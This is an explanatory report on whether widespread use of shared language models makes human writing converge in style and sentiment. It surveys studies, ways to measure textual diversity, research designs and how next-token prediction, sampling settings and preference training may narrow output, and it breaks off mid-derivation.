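# Homogenisation of writing style and sentiment through shared language models

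## What does it mean for writing to become more alike?

Homogenisation of writing means that texts by different writers become more alike. Interest in it has grown since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and a great many people began to draft and edit with the same few language models. A language model is a program that predicts text and can write, continue or rewrite a passage on request. Researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science now ask whether emails, essays and articles by different people are becoming more similar in wording and tone, and whether the shared models are the reason.

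Three customers of a bank might each draft a complaint and ask the same chatbot to make it more professional. The first is furious about an overdraft fee and writes in short bursts, half of them in capitals. The second apologises twice before she mentions a missing transfer. The third begins with his mother's illness and mentions his frozen account only in the last line. The chatbot improves each email by putting the problem first, ordering the dates and making the tone firm and courteous. Each email is now more useful to a complaints handler, but a handler who reads all three will struggle to tell which customer was furious, which was embarrassed and which was worn out.

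There is good evidence that editing with a language model can improve writing. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) took 20 real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and had ChatGPT edit each one three times, once for clarity, once for coherence and once for professionalism. They then asked 490 people to rate the originals and the edits. The originals averaged 4.16 out of 7 for professionalism, while the edits averaged between 5.86 and 5.95, whichever quality ChatGPT had been asked to improve. Ratings for clarity and coherence followed the same pattern. Getting nearly the same average from three different instructions hints that the edits made the complaints more alike, but an average can't show this, because all 20 might have improved and stayed as different from one another as before.

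Homogenisation is a property of a collection of texts, not of a single text. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs, and notes that help from a model may raise the quality of each piece while variation between people falls. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applies an analogy from ecology to a model's output, and the analogy also works for a collection of texts by many people. One can sort the texts into kinds, as an ecologist sorts animals into species, and calculate each kind's share of the total. The collection becomes homogenised when one kind, or a very few, come to dominate it.

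The answer depends on which texts are compared. In *Language models and language change*, Trott doubts that many texts from one model must be less varied than many texts from many people. A million people would surely write more variously than one person producing the same amount of text, but a model is exposed in training to far more styles than any one person meets, and users can prompt it in countless ways. The million people may also all post on the same forum and already sound much alike. Trott still guesses that two users' posts would usually differ more than two outputs of one model, but says this needs evidence.

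### Style, sentiment and content

Texts can become more alike in style, sentiment or content. Style is how something is said, including word choice, sentence structure, punctuation and formality. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, which researchers usually express as a single score. Content is the facts, claims and examples in a text.

A single sentiment score can miss a loss of emotional variety. A frightened complaint and a sarcastic one can both score as strongly negative, and if polishing turned both into calm disappointment, the score might hardly change. It therefore helps to look also at emotional range, which is how much the feelings in a set of texts vary in kind and intensity. Style and feeling also overlap. Humour, for example, is a matter of wording but also conveys a mood. *PersonaMail* (2026), which concerns email, describes a model that writes a polite, generic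 message and leaves out the casualness, humour and cultural references that the sender would naturally have used.

Content is easier to separate from style and sentiment than those two are from each other. After the chatbot has finished, the bank customers still have three different grievances, but they express them in a similar way. The reverse can happen when students take their ideas from one model and write them up in their own words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an analysis of 880,000 text records in which the core content stayed the same while the texts grew more alike. It also says that the controlled experiments on homogenisation only partly support the claim that models make writing more uniform. Some of those experiments concern the ideas people came up with, and people who have similar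 ideas do not necessarily write similar sentences. This report covers style and sentiment, and includes content only where a study measured it together with them.

### A change in the average, or a loss of variety

A mean shift is a change in the average of a feature, and it can happen with no loss of variety. Suppose five complaints score 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 for formality on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 5. If polishing adds two points to each, the scores become 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and the average rises to 7. Every complaint sounds more formal, but the differences between them are the same as before.

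Suppose instead that polishing pulls the five complaints toward the middle and the scores become 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average is still 5, so someone tracking only averages would see no change, even though most of the difference between the writers has gone. Homogenisation refers to this loss of spread.

A shift in the average and a loss of variety can happen together, which is why people confuse them. A chatbot that moves every complaint to a score of about 8 raises the average and reduces the differences between complaints. But the average can also rise while the spread widens. If five colleagues all score about 5, and two of them start polishing their writing with a model and jump to 9, the office has two styles instead of one. If the other three follow, the variety disappears again. So a group that is still adopting a model could become more varied for a while, even if the polished texts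 all look alike.

Much of the evidence that people find most striking concerns averages. Trott reviews work finding that words such as "delves" became far more frequent in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release than earlier trends predicted. This is a rise in average use, which could mean that many authors started using these words or that a few used them heavily. It doesn't measure how much the authors' writing now differs in other ways.

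Even solid evidence that writing has become less varied does not establish the cause. If a bank replaces its complaints address with a web form that has boxes for the date, the amount and the remedy, complaints will become more alike even if no one uses a language model. A change in who complains could have the same effect. To attribute the change to language models, a researcher needs a comparison that holds these factors constant, or at least a good record of how the writing was changing before the models came into use.

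### Writing with a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, the system selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Older programs did something similar using counts of which words followed which in short, fixed windows. Current models make these predictions using billions of numbers adjusted during training on enormous collections of text.

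People write with these programs in three main ways. In full drafting, the model writes the text from a person's request. With suggestions while typing, the program offers continuations that the person can accept or ignore. In polishing, the person asks the model to improve a finished draft while keeping its meaning, as the bank customers did. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) places writing aids on a spectrum from spelling and grammar checkers to tools that generate whole articles, and notes that it can become unclear whether the primary author is the person or the model.

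Changing existing text seems to be the most common writing request. According to United Nations University, in about two-thirds of the writing tasks people bring to ChatGPT, they ask it to modify text they supply. That figure includes translation and critique, so it overstates how often people want polishing alone. Even so, it means that the wording the model replaces is often a writer's own.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is one of its three leading uses, along with practical guidance and searching for information. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that writing comes up more often in work conversations than in others. These data exclude company accounts, so they probably understate business use. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that around half of US adults use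 chatbots and 24% use them daily.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl web archive and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. Chavda's figure for English-language pages in July 2026 is lower, at 10%, probably in part because it covers only pages that one detector flagged for significant signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues use two detectors, correct for false alarms and missed cases, and include any page with AI-edited text.

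The growth is also uneven. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how well other sites link to them. In the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained text generated or edited by a model, compared with 27.5% in the least-connected group. The least-connected group includes small businesses and personal sites, among them a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, and presumably used to supply much of the web's odd and unprofessional prose. These estimates only measure use, so a quarter of all pages could contain a model's wording and still differ widely, depending on what people asked for and how much they changed afterwards.

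### Whether convergence is a loss

Long before chatbots, style guides, spellcheckers and machine translation moved many people toward common forms, and few readers want irregular spelling back. Standard forms help readers get to the point, and they spare writers from being judged on form instead of content.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, think that language models are a more serious matter. They argue that the training text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, and that models favour likely continuations over rare ones, so the output leans toward the common patterns in an already skewed sample. People borrow that output for their own writing, and some of it returns as training text for later models. They fear that this will narrow perspective and reasoning as well as wording, and shift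 them toward the habits of wealthier English-speaking groups. People who never use a chatbot may also be affected. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an account from the researchers' own university, Sourati describes the pressure to match the way everyone else now seems to write.

The paper, which appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Sourati and colleagues write mostly of a risk, while Grimmett goes further and says that cognitive diversity is already shrinking worldwide. Some of the paper's claims are easier to test than others. A program can count the phrases that essays share, but it is much harder to establish whether their writers reason more alike, and similar prose would not be enough to show that they do. Sourati and colleagues also accept that models' influence on everyday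 writing is "not inherently negative", since models can make communication more efficient and warmer in tone.

For some writers, the whole benefit of a language model is that it writes in the standard register. Shin and colleagues estimate that using a model raised a consumer's chance of getting relief from a financial firm by 6.9 percentage points. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of who chooses to use one, they used differences between neighbourhoods in internet access and in the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People who would otherwise have been less likely to succeed were more likely to use a model, and Shin and colleagues call the technology an "equalizer". Harris (2026), writing from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, says AI helps people overcome language and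 literacy barriers but also leads to needlessly long submissions and invented laws.

The advantage may not last. By March 2024, when the American data end, AI had probably written or helped to write just under 10% of complaints, so a polished letter could still stand out from many rough ones. The travel site The Points Guy describes AI-written complaints with bulleted evidence, the tone of a legal brief and hard deadlines. Companies often ignore the ones that have little basis in fact, according to the site. If complaint handlers learn to recognise this style at a glance, it could start to count against people with a sound case.

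Much of this disagreement is about what the writing is for. A refund request can sound like every other one without losing much that its author cared about. But the reader of a college application essay wants to know who the applicant is, and Sourati and colleagues cite these essays as a place where the narrowing already shows. Trott thinks convergence is the likelier outcome because most people use one of a handful of models with default settings, but says less variety "isn't necessarily a bad thing". Choosing words at random would maximise variety without improving the writing. Trott also allows that heavily personalised models might instead split language into countless private dialects, or that people might start to avoid whatever sounds like a chatbot, beginning with the em-dash.

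Others may doubt that language models caused much of the convergence, and Sourati and colleagues offer some support for this doubt. They write that global communication technologies were already contributing to a gradual decline in linguistic variation before language models arrived. If so, texts that were already converging in 2019 would probably have still been converging in 2024 without chatbots, and anyone comparing one year before ChatGPT with one year after would wrongly attribute the whole change to language models.

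## How is convergence in style and sentiment measured?

Researchers measure whether texts have become more alike in two main ways. They either compare the texts in pairs and average the similarities, or score every text on some feature, such as formality, and calculate how widely the scores vary. Many studies also report how varied the vocabulary is within each text, which doesn't show how much writers differ from one another, although it is often treated as evidence of that.

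*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a comparison of scoring methods, notes that human judgements of diversity are hard to collect reliably because people tend to confuse how varied texts are with how good they are.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, give each essay a homogenisation score, which is its average similarity to every other essay on the same topic:

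hom(d | t) = (1 / (|D_t| − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′)

Here D_t is the set of essays on topic t, |D_t| is the number of essays in that set, and the sum runs over every essay d′ other than d. The average of these scores over all the essays is the score for the whole collection, and a higher score means the essays are more alike. Each essay is compared only with others on the same topic, because two essays about screen time will share words that neither shares with an essay about school.

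The result depends on the choice of sim. Rouge-L measures shared wording by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. "I am deeply unhappy about this fee" and "I am unhappy with the fee" share the sequence "I am unhappy fee". Those four words make up four-sevenths of the first sentence and two-thirds of the second, and combining the two fractions gives a similarity of 0.62. "This charge has upset me a lot" makes the same complaint but would score far lower against either sentence.

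BERTScore handles paraphrase better. It uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then matches each word with the closest word in the other text, so "charge" can match "fee", and averages the similarity scores. A simpler method turns each whole text into one embedding and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and much lower for unrelated texts.

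Scores based on meaning are a poor measure of style, and studies of polishing use the cosine mainly to check that an edit kept the meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites. Even 0.84 looks high compared with the scores for random pairs of texts (0.22) and pairs from the same source (0.28). These baselines are essential because every embedding model has its own scale. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (the analysis of 880,000 texts mentioned earlier), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used a different embedding model and found that 87% of similarities were above 0.95, but this doesn't show that their rewrites stayed closer to the originals than van Nuenen's did.

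A text and its edited version can have a high cosine similarity even when the edit reverses the meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The two versions share a topic and nearly all their vocabulary, so their embeddings would probably be close together.

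BERTScore may also hardly vary at all. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied it to news articles, journalists' summaries of them and summaries by six language models. The averages all fell between 0.67 and 0.70 and didn't separate human from model writing. The score can still be useful, since Padmakumar and He got the same pattern from BERTScore as from Rouge-L, but an unchanged BERTScore is weak evidence that nothing has changed in the writing.

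Scores based on pairs of essays are also not independent of one another. Ten essays make 45 pairs, and each essay is in nine of them, so one very odd essay lowers the scores of all the others. Padmakumar and He compare groups with an ordinary t-test, which assumes independent scores, and this may make the result look more certain than it is. A safer choice is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. Padmakumar and He use one for a related measure, the share of distinct key points in a set of essays.

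Comparing every pair of texts in a large collection takes too long, but compressing them together with a program such as gzip is quicker. These programs store repeated strings only once, so a hundred similar essays joined into one file shrink more than a hundred different ones. Replacing every word with its part of speech before compressing also reveals repeated sentence patterns where the words differ. This part-of-speech score showed more differences between human and model summaries than any other score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*.

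### The spread of scores

The other approach starts by scoring each text. Suppose five essays have these sentiment scores on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and a model then edits them in one of two ways.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original essays | −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Each score raised by 0.2 | −0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
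| Scores drawn together | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the mean. For the original essays, the distances are 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The average of their squares is the variance, 0.232, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.48. In the second row, only the mean has changed, while the scores in the third row have also lost most of their spread. A study that published only the means would report both rows as "more positive".

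Researchers often compare two spreads with Levene's test. It replaces each score with its distance from the middle score of its group, then checks whether the average distance differs between the groups by more than chance would explain. The average distance is 0.40 for the original essays and 0.08 in the third row. With only five essays in each group, even this large a difference gives a p-value just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

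Spread is harder to estimate than an average, and small studies can easily miss a change in it. Even averages can be hard to compare in a small study. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) found no significant differences in vocabulary or in similarity to model output between students with different amounts of access to a model, but it acknowledged having little statistical power, so the result is weak evidence either way.

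Because variance is in squared units, a percentage fall in variance is larger than the corresponding fall in standard deviation, which is closer to what people mean by how far apart texts are. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting by a model cut the variance of writing complexity by 21–50%, which is a fall of 11–29% in standard deviation.

The complexity score in that study combines five features. One is the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically in a sentence. The other four concern vocabulary, such as how evenly a text uses its words and how many words it uses only once. A fall in the variance of this score is therefore good evidence that texts have become more alike in vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they have become more alike in style generally. Two of the vocabulary features also change with the length of a text. If a model trims long drafts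 and expands short ones, the variance could fall partly because the texts are now of similar length.

Van Nuenen ran Levene's test for differences in variance on each of 58 features, and also measured the texts' average distance from their common centre across all the features together. For one model, the variance fell in 78% of the features, with a median fall of 26%, while the average distance fell by only 9%. Both results point to convergence, but a reader who saw only the feature-by-feature results would think the change was much bigger.

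### Vocabulary, grammar and function words

The oldest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. A moving-average version avoids this by averaging the ratio over a fixed-size window that slides through the text. The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) counts how many words go by before the running ratio drops to a threshold, usually 0.72, then restarts the count. The score is the average length of these stretches, calculated forwards and backwards through the text, and it rises with more varied vocabulary.

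All of these measures describe a single text. If 30 students handed in the same richly worded essay, each copy would have a high MTLD, but the class's essays would have no variety.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* says that the conference's prose did not homogenise, mainly because length-matched MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, rose by 19% between the papers of 2021–2023 and those of 2024–2026. But MTLD measures variety within each paper, so its average can rise even if papers become more alike. The study's only direct test of convergence, by its own description, was a count of the four-word phrases that occurred in more than one paper. That count rose modestly from 2021 to 2025 and then fell back in 2026.

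Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies on habits that writers rarely think about. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are especially useful because they depend little on a text's subject. Stylometrists also count parts of speech, contractions, commas and first-person pronouns. Burrows's Delta is a standard way to measure the distance between texts using function words. It scales the frequency of each common word by how much that frequency usually varies in the collection, then averages the absolute differences between two texts across all the words.

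Stylometric methods can show that writing changed without showing whether it converged. The CHI researchers trained a program to distinguish pre-2024 papers from later ones using only 157 function words. Given one paper from each period, it would identify the later one about 86% of the time. When they split the papers at 2014 instead, a year with no notable event, the figure was 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence of a change in average style that new research topics can't explain. But the program would do just as well if the later papers differed from one another as much as the earlier ones did.

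### Scoring sentiment and emotion

The simplest sentiment tools use a dictionary. VADER, part of the free software library Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), rates each emotional word, adjusts for negation and emphasis, and adds up the ratings. It then converts the total, s, into a score between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15).

That formula can by itself make scores less spread out. Suppose two essays have totals of 4 and 8, which become scores of 0.72 and 0.90. A model then adds positive wording that raises both totals by 8, to 12 and 16. The totals are as far apart as before, but the scores are now 0.95 and 0.97. The gap has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.02 because the scale flattens near its maximum. Long essays are especially affected because they build up large totals, and VADER was designed for short social media posts. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results reduces the problem.

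Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a commercial program common in psychology, calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of more than 90 categories. Its tone score combines positive and negative words into one number, so it can miss a change that affects both. Positive and negative words both became more frequent in the edited essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, and a net score would have shown much less change than a reader would notice.

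The NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive and negative sentiment. Researchers usually calculate the share of a text's words that falls under each category. A simple count doesn't account for context, so the "happy" in "not happy" still counts towards joy.

The share of emotion words also depends on how many other words the text contains. In van Nuenen's rewrites, the share of emotion words rose by 14% while the share of function words fell by 8%. If function words made up half of the original stories, that fall alone would raise the share of all other words by about 8%. Tighter prose could therefore account for around half of the apparent increase in emotion.

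Dictionaries are also unreliable outside ordinary prose by fluent writers. In a medical abstract, "depression", "risk" and "error" may count as negative feeling when the researchers are only reporting what they studied. In second-language writing, dictionaries can miss feelings that are there. If a learner writes "I was very dissapointed", an exact-match dictionary misses the emotion because the word is misspelled. Once a model corrects the spelling, the word matches the dictionary and the essay seems to have become more emotional. Correctly spelled words can also mislead, as when a learner writes "I was boring in the lesson" to mean "I was bored".

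Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, used NLTK to score the sentiment of stories and articles by 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong. Students who had newer models wrote with more positive sentiment and made fewer spelling errors, so part of the difference in sentiment might come from the dictionary recognising more of their words. The researchers suggest that the variety of sentiment among weaker students may have fallen. That could well be true, but they report group averages and no measure of spread, so their data can't distinguish the second row of the table above from the third.

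A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, rather than relying on a fixed list. It can use the whole sentence, so it has some chance of recognising sarcasm. Its accuracy depends on how similar the new texts are to the ones it learned from, and a classifier trained on film reviews may do badly on school essays. If polished sentences express emotion in more conventional ways, a classifier may also label edited texts more accurately than the original drafts. Comparing the two will then mix a change in feeling with a change in error rate.

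Some researchers now use language models as the classifiers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, had several models label the emotion of each sentence in 57,954 school essays. In a pilot, agreement with human experts was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the full run, the labels agreed with one another at 0.98, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were correct.

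### Emotional range within an essay and across a class

Wang and colleagues use these labels to calculate the emotional range of an essay. The measure is Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory for how evenly something is spread over categories:

ES = −Σ e_i log e_i

Here e_i is the share of sentences with emotion i, and the sum covers the eight emotions. (The paper prints e_i / n, where n is the number of sentences. This makes sense only if e_i is a count.) With natural logarithms, an essay in which every sentence is angry scores 0. An essay that is half joy and half sadness scores 0.69, and one split equally among all eight emotions scores 2.08, the maximum.

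The formula ignores intensity, so mild irritation and fury count the same. An essay that is furious from start to finish scores 0. Wang and colleagues read a low score as a sign that an essay is emotionally flat or monotonous, but few readers would call this one flat. Length affects the score too. An essay of three sentences with one emotion each can't score above 1.10, so a revision that adds sentences may raise the score just by making room for more emotions.

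More importantly for homogenisation, the score measures the range of emotion within one essay rather than the variety across essays. If every essay in a class has equal shares of fear, sadness, trust and joy, each scores 1.39, which is quite high, even though they all have the same emotional make-up. In a class where each essay sticks to a single emotion but all eight are equally represented, every essay scores 0, even though the class as a whole is very varied.

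To tell these classes apart, one can average the emotion shares over the whole class, calculate the entropy of that average and subtract the average entropy of the individual essays. The first class gets 1.39 − 1.39 = 0, and the second gets 2.08 − 0 = 2.08. The difference (a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 when every essay has the same mix of emotions, and it rises as the mixes grow apart. Wang and colleagues report the average entropy for drafts and revisions, which shows only whether the typical essay gained emotional range.

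### Common traps

Differences in text length distort more measures than any other problem does. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, diversity scores aren't meaningfully comparable between texts of different lengths. The crude remedy is to cut every text to the length of the shortest, but the measures then cover a smaller share of the longer texts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* calculated several measures on the first 1,500 words of each paper, which was 41% of a typical paper from before 1996 but only 15.5% of a recent one. This compared a large part of each old paper with little more than the introduction of each new one, so the study also ran the measures on full texts, and the results agreed.

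The number of texts also matters, because a phrase has more chances to recur in a larger set. The CHI researchers at first held only the total number of words constant from year to year. Because papers had grown longer, this gave them 31 papers for the early years and nine for the recent ones, and shared phrasing seemed to decline. They corrected this by drawing 25 papers from every year. They then found that the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which was in 20 of the 25 papers drawn from that year but in only 6% of the papers from 2019. Signatures and legal disclaimers are likely to cause the same problem in collections of emails.

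Lists of words typical of chatbots are easy to use but go out of date quickly. In CHI papers, use of "delve" rose sharply in 2024 and was back to its old level by 2026, when "underscore" was still rising. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Tapestry", another supposed sign of a chatbot, peaked at the conference in 1995, when researchers were writing about software called Tapestry.

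Differences in topic and genre can be mistaken for differences between writers. Susanto and colleagues compared students who used early models to write stories in 2022 with other students who wrote feature articles after ChatGPT's release. The genre changed along with the models, and articles may differ in tone from stories whichever model is used. Mixing genres within a sample can also mislead. Van Nuenen's sample combined transcribed speech, Reddit posts and written recollections. Rewriting removed many contractions from the speech and slightly increased them in the recollections, which were already fairly formal. The overall variance in such a sample could fall because the genres became more alike, even if the people within each genre stayed as different as before. Calculating the spread separately for each genre would show whether writers within a genre had also converged.

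AI-text detectors also introduce errors. Sourati and colleagues used Binoculars, which flags text that a language model could predict unusually well. They cite benchmark results in which it catches more than 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human ones. Suppose the true rates are 95% and 1%, and 2,000 texts in a collection of 100,000 are AI-written. The detector would correctly flag 1,900 texts and wrongly flag 980, so about a third of the flagged texts would be by people. Its accuracy is still unclear on texts that mix human and model writing, which may be the most common kind.

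Selecting texts with detectors of this type also risks circularity, because they pick out predictable prose, and a group selected for being predictable is likely to look homogeneous whoever wrote it. Detectors also tend to wrongly flag writing that departs from standard English, so the supposed AI group may contain many second-language writers.

Finally, diversity can rise by one measure and fall by another. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, therefore treat vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning as separate dimensions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that training models to follow instructions made their vocabulary more diverse but their syntax and meaning less so. In the essays collected by Padmakumar and He, the variety of single words was almost the same with and without a model, but people who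 used one repeated more five-word phrases. Van Nuenen's rewrites each had a wider vocabulary than the original story, but as a group they were more alike. The same data can therefore support both the claim that a model enriched people's writing and the claim that it made them sound alike.

### What each research design can say about cause

A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence that access to a model changes what people write. Chance decides who gets the model, so the groups should otherwise be similar. If the texts in one group vary more than those in the other, by more than chance would produce, access to the model is probably the cause. Padmakumar and He had each of their 38 writers work in three conditions: alone, with a basic model, and with a model that had been through preference training. They also randomised the order and the topics, and this design largely rules out differences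 between people as an explanation. But the writers were paid, wrote short essays and had to request suggestions at least five times per essay when they had a model, so the results may not apply to people who use a chatbot only occasionally.

A randomised trial can lose the benefit of randomisation in its analysis. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of 100 participants access to a model. They then divided these 55 into light and heavy users, according to how much of the text the model had generated, and compared the heavy users with the 45 people who had no access. But heavy use wasn't randomly assigned. People with weaker opinions on the topic, or less interest in the task, may have been more inclined to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been different even without it. The researchers set the sorting rule before the analysis, which prevented them from choosing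 a convenient cut-off but didn't make the groups comparable. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would keep the benefit of randomisation, but including people who barely used the model would dilute the effect.

To isolate a model's effect on writing, researchers have it edit texts written before ChatGPT's release and compare the two versions. The topic and author stay the same, so there is little doubt that the model caused the differences. But this method leaves out the user, who might reject many of the changes or ask for something unusual. These studies also tend to use the same instruction for every text, which may well make the results more uniform than they would be in real use.

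People also change a text when they revise it, so a study of model rewriting is stronger if it includes human revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues used 2021 drafts by 86 students, expert feedback on them, and the students' second drafts. They gave the models the first drafts and the feedback, so they could compare the models' changes with the students' own.

Only before-and-after comparisons use writing as it appeared in public, but they are also the least able to establish cause. Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity on Reddit, in local news and in research abstracts. Their statistical model separates the trend before ChatGPT's release from any sudden shift at the release and any change in slope afterwards. This separation matters because variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release.

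They also used a Granger causality test, which checks whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months improves predictions of the variance based on its own earlier values. Despite the test's name, a positive result shows only that changes in the share tend to come before changes in the variance, and a third factor could be driving both. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the test used the previous 20 months of both series and there were only 83 months of data.

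*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* benefits from a very long record. The researchers estimated from the data when each measure changed course, and compared the latest three-year shift with 37 earlier ones. Several word-level measures changed course between 2021 and 2023, before the first papers by people who could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024. This timing counts against ChatGPT as the original cause, but it may still have sped up the changes. Changes in the conference itself could also explain the results, since it had nearly tripled in size, drawn in new authors, shifted toward AI as a subject and replaced its page limit with a word limit. Tracking the same authors before and after they started using a model would rule out some of these explanations, but neither study did this.

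## Why would one model push different writers toward the same prose?

When the three bank customers ask the same chatbot for help, it starts from three different drafts, but the words it substitutes come from one shared set of probabilities instead of each customer's own habits. How similar the results are depends on how concentrated those probabilities are and on how much of the output each customer keeps.

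### Predicting likely text

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. For each token, the training program calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. Suppose half of all complaints begin "I am writing to complain", 30% begin "I was charged" and 20% begin "Can you explain". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives these openings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A perfectly trained model would therefore produce rare openings as often as people do.

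Even that model could make individual writers less distinctive. If one customer in ten always opens with a joke, a model that knows nothing about the writer will suggest a joke to everybody one time in ten, and the customer who always jokes will get a serious opening nine times out of ten. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of news text in which human writers differed more from one another than any of them differed from a language model, so in that sense the models wrote like an average journalist.

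Real models also learn rare patterns less well than common ones. According to Guo and colleagues, training pulls models toward the most frequent patterns because unusual styles and stories are underrepresented in the data. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models' output can be less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data, and that further training on examples could correct either error.

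Gude and colleagues provide some evidence on base models, which have had only the prediction training. They compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. They parsed the sentences with a detailed grammar of English and used Shannon entropy to measure the variety of grammatical constructions in each set. The base models used a narrower range of constructions than the journalists but a wider range of word types, meaning classes of words that behave differently in a sentence. So prediction training alone didn't make every aspect of the writing less varied.

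The settings used to generate text may explain some of the narrower grammar. One setting, temperature (T), raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one close to 0 makes the model produce the most likely token almost every time. Gude and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If the three complaint openings were single tokens, this would change their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.75, "Can you explain" would never appear.

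Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which higher temperatures made chatbots' answers to creativity tests more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p at 0.9. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 for 79% of model-question pairs.

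They then tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, and 61% of the similarities were still above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that min-p may be bad at increasing diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other settings. That is fair, but models that repeat themselves at a temperature of 1 must already have quite concentrated probabilities. Low temperatures can concentrate them further, but they can't be the original cause of the repetition.

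### Training on human preferences

A base model can continue a text but is unreliable at following requests, so developers train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then move to preference training. In a common form of preference training, people judge which answers are better, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements and adjust the model to produce answers with a high reward.

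Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows the output because people like familiar text. They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to find easily read text more truthful. If raters share this tendency, the reward for an answer y to a request x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference training, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The number α is the strength of the raters' bias toward typical text, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request.

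Preference training looks for the new set of probabilities, π, that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is known:

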